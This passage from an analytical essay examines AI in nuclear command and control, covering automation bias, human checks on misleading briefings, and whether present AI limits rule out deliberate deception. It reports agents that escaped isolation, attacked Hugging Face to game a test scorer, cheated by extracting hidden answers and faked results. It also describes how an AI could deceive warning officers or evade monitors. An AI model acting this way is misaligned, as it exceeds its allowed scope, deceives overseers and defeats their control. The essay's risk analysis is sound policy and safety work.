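In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention, and the others had only their instruments. When the computer gave no alert for an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, and students without it 97 per cent. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were always right.

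Experienced professionals make the same mistake. Mosier and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The computer falsely reported an engine fire while the other indicators showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared people who worked alone with two-person crews. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice what the computer had missed. NC3 relies heavily on the two-person rule, which protects against an officer who goes rogue, but two officers can make the same mistake if they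 trust the same screen.

People may follow a machine even after they have watched it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Paul Robinette and colleagues, 2016), a robot led people to a meeting room, and then a fire alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot when it guided them away, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

But people don't always trust machines too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Good training might therefore help warning staff, but a short introduction to AI might make them more likely to rely on it too much.

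We shouldn't apply these numbers directly to a president. Pilots who suspect an engine fire can shut that engine down at little risk, because an airliner can fly on the other. A mistaken nuclear launch would be catastrophic, so a president has good reason to demand more evidence than the pilots did. The experiments also didn't involve any real warning officers.

Still, many of the steps that bring a warning to the president are more like shutting down an engine. An analyst marks a track as probably hostile, a duty officer raises the confidence level, and a commander opens a conference. Each step seems a sensible precaution because someone more senior can still say no. By the time the warning reaches the president, several people appear to have confirmed it, although they may all have relied on the same software. He would be more careful than the pilots but have less chance to check the evidence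 himself.

### Could anyone catch a misleading briefing?

If AI distorts a briefing, no missile is launched unless a human acts on it. This gives people a chance to catch the distortion, and they have some advantages in doing so.

To fool the warning teams, false satellite data would usually have to match the radar data. It would also have to fit what intelligence officers know about the enemy's forces and leaders. A president could find out whether a reported Russian missile attack was real by waiting about 30 minutes, the time the missiles would take to arrive. If it was real, the president might lose some of the country's missiles and perhaps die, but submarines at sea could still retaliate.

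The strength of human authorisation therefore depends partly on whether leaders are willing to wait. In his speech, Kimball proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop report recommends checking whether changes in doctrine or simpler technology could provide the same benefits as AI with less risk. If a government changed its plans so that the president could safely wait an hour, he would gain more time than any faster software could give him.

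Comparing independent sensors also works only if the software behind them is independent. Suppose one program processes both the satellite and the radar data, and a fault makes it report an attack on both. In the ordinary-night example, an officer who thinks the reports are independent will put the chance of an attack at about 50 per cent. But the radar report adds no evidence if the same fault produced it, so the true figure is still about one in a thousand. Programs that combine many sources into one picture, such as the one the Defense Innovation Unit requested, could hide this problem from their users. A command could keep one source on separate software and let officers see its data directly.

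Governments can also search for such weaknesses before a crisis. In her article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Williams calls for "fail-safe reviews" that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how to protect nuclear weapons and related systems from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers could trace each item in a president's briefing to its source to see which ones depend on AI. They could also plant false reports during exercises and count how many the staff catch.

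Williams warns that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave mostly as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Developers also replace AI models every few months, so a review that takes a year might approve a system that has already been replaced. To avoid this, the military would have to freeze the software or repeat the tests after every update.

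Several proposals would define "human control" more precisely. Kimball wants AI used in early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and would bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, whether in war plans or during a conflict. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) also calls for militaries to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear planning.

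Physical disconnection is an excellent way to stop software from sending an order, but the software can still influence one, because a briefer will carry its assessment to the president. Shanahan's disclosure rule addresses this influence better, since a president who knows that an AI wrote part of his briefing can ask what the other evidence shows. The rule will fail if an analyst uses a chatbot without saying so, or doesn't know that a report from another agency came from one.

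The workshop report recommends turning human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine. One requirement could be that staff catch a set share of planted false warnings under realistic time pressure, without help from the software that produced them. A unit that forwarded nearly all of them would fail, even if a person had approved each one. This would measure whether the humans in the loop control anything, and none of the official promises includes such a measure.

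### Deliberate action and plain error

Human authorisation protects against deliberate action by an AI and against ordinary error in different ways. If an AI set out to cause a launch by itself, the codes, locks and crews would very probably stop it, whatever its motive. Most films on the subject show this scenario, which is also the one the existing barriers handle best. The barriers do not depend on anyone understanding how the AI works.

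An AI that set out to mislead the president would be harder to stop. It could wait for a crisis, when people expect an attack, and it could learn which evidence the duty officers look for. Some agents have misled their superiors in simulations, though in much simpler settings. But the AI would need to influence several sources of evidence at once, and its plan would fail if the president chose to wait. It would also need a reason to want a launch, and a nuclear strike would rarely help an agent finish a task or keep running.

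Ordinary errors need no motive, and many have occurred. Codes and locks do not stop a launch based on a false warning, because the president's order would be genuine. Preventing the launch then depends on people doubting the warning. They have a better chance of catching an error than a deceptive AI, because an error does not adapt. The clouds that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 did not affect the ground radar. If one program had processed the data from both, Petrov might have seen an attack that his radar appeared to confirm.

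## Whether the limits of current systems still answer the concern

Many people answer the fear that an AI might try to mislead a president by saying that today's AI could not do this. They make five claims: AI systems have no lasting goals, cannot carry out long plans, cannot act outside their assigned task, and have no access to nuclear networks, and no military would field anything so unreliable.

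Any one of these five claims would answer the fear that an AI in NC3 will turn on people, if it were true without exception. But the claim sceptics rely on must stay true for as long as the system is in service, which in NC3 can be decades.

### Goals that outlast a conversation

A chatbot keeps nothing between conversations unless somebody saves it, so it is hard to see how a chatbot could hold on to a plan for months. In simulated nuclear crises, models often gave different answers to the same question, which doesn't suggest a steady purpose either.

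An agent is different because its instructions contain a goal and it can keep notes. For example, an agent that maintains a satellite link gets the same goal every time it starts and can read its notes from the day before.

In an incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked towards one aim for days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers, two from METR (a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety group), then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. The paper reports that an agent that had helped to start the effort passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget, which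 then gave out work to hundreds of others.

The agents' aim still came from their task, which was a cybersecurity test. Nothing suggests that they would have kept that aim in their next job, although the investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training. Sceptics can reasonably say that nobody has found a model carrying a secret goal from one job to another. But an agent doesn't need a goal of its own to treat a technician as an obstacle to its task, and in NC3 its operators would give it a task that lasts for years.

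### How long a plan can be

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the best-known measure of what agents can do by themselves. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

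The first five figures in this table are from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model, with date of release or measurement | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
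| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Between 11.3 and more than 270 hours |

The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks are that long. GPT-5.6 Sol has such a wide range because it often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate rises as METR counts more of the cheating as success, and METR considers none of the resulting figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

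A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a short horizon might therefore be very good at a particular long task, and testers would have to try that task to find out.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker at those that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse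 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

An agent in NC3 trying to deceive an experienced warning officer with a false report would have to judge what she knows and what would make her suspicious. Models have improved least in this kind of situation. Companies can train a model on mathematics or code by having a program check its answers, but no program can check whether a false report would convince her.

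Results from ordinary work give the sceptics further support. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks should do far better than this. METR points out that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on data from real work. He finds that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

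At lower success rates, however, OpenAI's figures show rapid growth in the length of tasks its agents can complete. In October the agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had completed two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months.

The success rate an agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. If it can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, a 35 per cent chance of success is plenty. An agent trying to deceive a warning team might get only one attempt. If its plan had ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would have about an 11 per cent chance.

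But agents can also work together. Wijk and colleagues think the agents in the July incident achieved things that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have. The present limits on planning are a good answer to the fear of an elaborate deception, but not to the fear of simple interference, such as holding back a message for ten minutes, which can do harm with hardly any planning.

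### Outside the assigned task

AI systems can now act outside their assigned task. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

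The agents' reasons had little to do with people. The test's designers had accidentally included some problems that could not be solved in the permitted way. Agents given these problems looked for a way to get a cheat past the scorer, the program that marked their answers. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

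The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI had not included such a check, and a cheat the agents found within hours would have worked. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and attacked a real company along the way.

The incident is strong evidence of overreach but not of hostility. The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold information about the scorer. The incident also doesn't suggest a wish to survive, since some agents deliberately ended their own runs to produce information for the others. Many of these agents were almost out of budget or already expected to fail, which weakens this evidence, but agents with a strong drive to keep running would probably still have refused to end their runs.

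The circumstances were unusual too. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent" and did not intend to release. The test was about hacking, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done anything worse in other conditions. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

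One of the three investigators, Ajeya Cotra, was much more alarmed than these findings may suggest. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and stressed that this was her personal view. Her alarm is a reasonable response to how well the agents coordinated and how long they persisted, but "takeover" seems a misleading description of their goal, because they were trying to pass a test.

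Before the July attack, METR had already documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others faked results. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will fix this.

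People could easily give an agent in NC3 an impossible task by accident. For example, an officer might ask it to determine within three minutes whether a faint signal is a missile, when there isn't enough data to tell. An agent that behaved like those in July might look for another way to produce an acceptable answer, such as altering a confidence score.

METR takes some reassurance from how obvious GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was, because people would probably notice more serious misbehaviour as well. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A military that tested a model and found no misbehaviour would also struggle to tell whether the model had behaved well or had avoided detection.

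### Networks cut off from the internet

The claim that AI has no way into nuclear networks usually rests on those networks being "air-gapped", meaning that no cable or radio link connects them to other networks. An air gap is valuable protection because an agent on a company's servers cannot log in to the network or send it commands, and an agent inside cannot copy itself to the internet. The agents in the July incident could not have reached Hugging Face from a truly air-gapped network.

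An air-gapped network, meaning one with no internet connection, still needs software from outside. Around 2010, a malicious program called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were air-gapped. It probably arrived on a USB drive. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden code in an update from SolarWinds, an American software supplier. Thousands of customers had installed the update, including US government departments.

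Suppliers sign their updates digitally so customers can check that nobody altered them on the way. This does not help if an attacker alters the update before the supplier signs it, as happened at SolarWinds. An AI agent with access to a supplier's systems could also introduce a fault before signing, through overreach or error.

Learned systems are harder to check than ordinary code, which engineers can read line by line, at least in principle. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. If a contractor trains a model elsewhere and the military installs it on a separate network, the separation does not correct bad behavior the model learned in training.

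A warning network also needs data from satellites, radars and intelligence agencies. Engineers can build a link that carries data in but not out. False data can still come in, including a chatbot's mistakes in another agency's intelligence report.

Separation can fail, as it did in the July incident. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they were able to communicate through an internal service they all used. Two systems that seem separate may also depend on the same supplier, data or maintenance staff. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy's secret cyberattacks have already compromised its systems.

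There is very little public evidence on how far any of this applies to NC3. The Pentagon, for good reasons, does not publish which outside connections NC3 has or how it checks updates, so outsiders cannot establish whether AI has a way in.

An agent is much more likely to get into NC3 because a military installs it there than by breaking in, and separation from the internet would not prevent a military from installing it. The attack on Hugging Face is not evidence that agents could break into NC3, because a public website, unlike a nuclear network, has to accept files from strangers.

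### Would a military field it?

Militaries have good reasons to reject an agent that exceeds its task. They want predictable systems, and the safety rules for warheads already set numerical limits on failure. If a company under strong commercial pressure will hold back a model for straying from its assignment, a nuclear command has even more reason to do so.

War could weaken this caution. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war might lead to a loss of control over AI. A government short of time and resources may field a system before it is safe, especially if safety measures make the system slower or less capable. In a long war it may also lose trained staff and replace them with AI for intelligence and coordination, which would give the AI more information and more freedom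 to act. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work, and accept that the preference for reliable military systems may prove stronger than these pressures.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race between the United States and China to create similar pressure. They also point out that AI abilities progress unevenly, so a system may perform very well and still miss something people grasp intuitively. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) says that nuclear-armed states are already "rapidly integrating AI" into their nuclear operations. The association campaigns on this issue and gives no examples there, so its statement is weak evidence of how far integration has gone.

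A military can reject an unreliable system only if it knows the system is unreliable. Even METR, which specialises in testing models, could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent in a warning centre might work well for years without its operators ever having a real attack to test it on.

Agents are also more reliable at some tasks than others. At OpenAI, they succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Monitoring is also much of what staff in a command centre do. A cautious military could therefore reasonably let an agent monitor a network even if it refused to let one plan anything. The agent would then have a modest role in NC3, which the military might later extend.

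### Which limits will last

Some limits follow from how a system is built. A classifier does not plan, a language model without tools can affect the world only through people who read its output, and an agent without launch codes cannot write a valid order. The sceptics' best arguments rest on these limits, because progress in AI does not weaken them.

The limits of current systems last only until somebody changes the design, and the change may look minor. Suppose a command uses a classifier to label tracks, and later adds an agent that reads the labels, requests more data and selects which reports to forward. The system as a whole can now plan, even though the classifier is the same.

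The other limits are facts about present models. Agents fail at almost two-thirds of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks, even with nobody trying to stop them. A plot against the operators of a nuclear network would probably take longer than these tasks, depend on judging people, and might fail if one officer became suspicious. There is also no public evidence that any such agent is in NC3 today. For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about deliberate deception.

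It is much less clear how long this will remain true. If a 16-hour horizon doubled every four months, in line with METR's chart, it would reach about 8,200 hours in three years, or roughly four years of full-time work. Naam gives good reasons to doubt such extrapolations. But even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach 128 hours in three years, or about three working weeks. The Pentagon is now choosing NC3 equipment that will probably be in use much longer than that three-year period.

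Progress may also speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, although AI could not yet make the most important contributions by itself. AI's dependence on people for electricity and repairs is likely to last longer, but it could also end.

Sceptics claim that agents are too unreliable to carry out long plans, and that militaries do not want them for the same reason. If agents become reliable, both protections will disappear together, and the agents that militaries trust will be the ones most capable of carrying out a plan.

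A system that is reliable at a task may also go beyond it. The agents in July were persistent and inventive, qualities a buyer might want, but they used them on something nobody had asked for. A government that wants a limit it can count on for decades should therefore build it into the design. For example, where a classifier can do the job, the government can buy one and keep agents away from its output.
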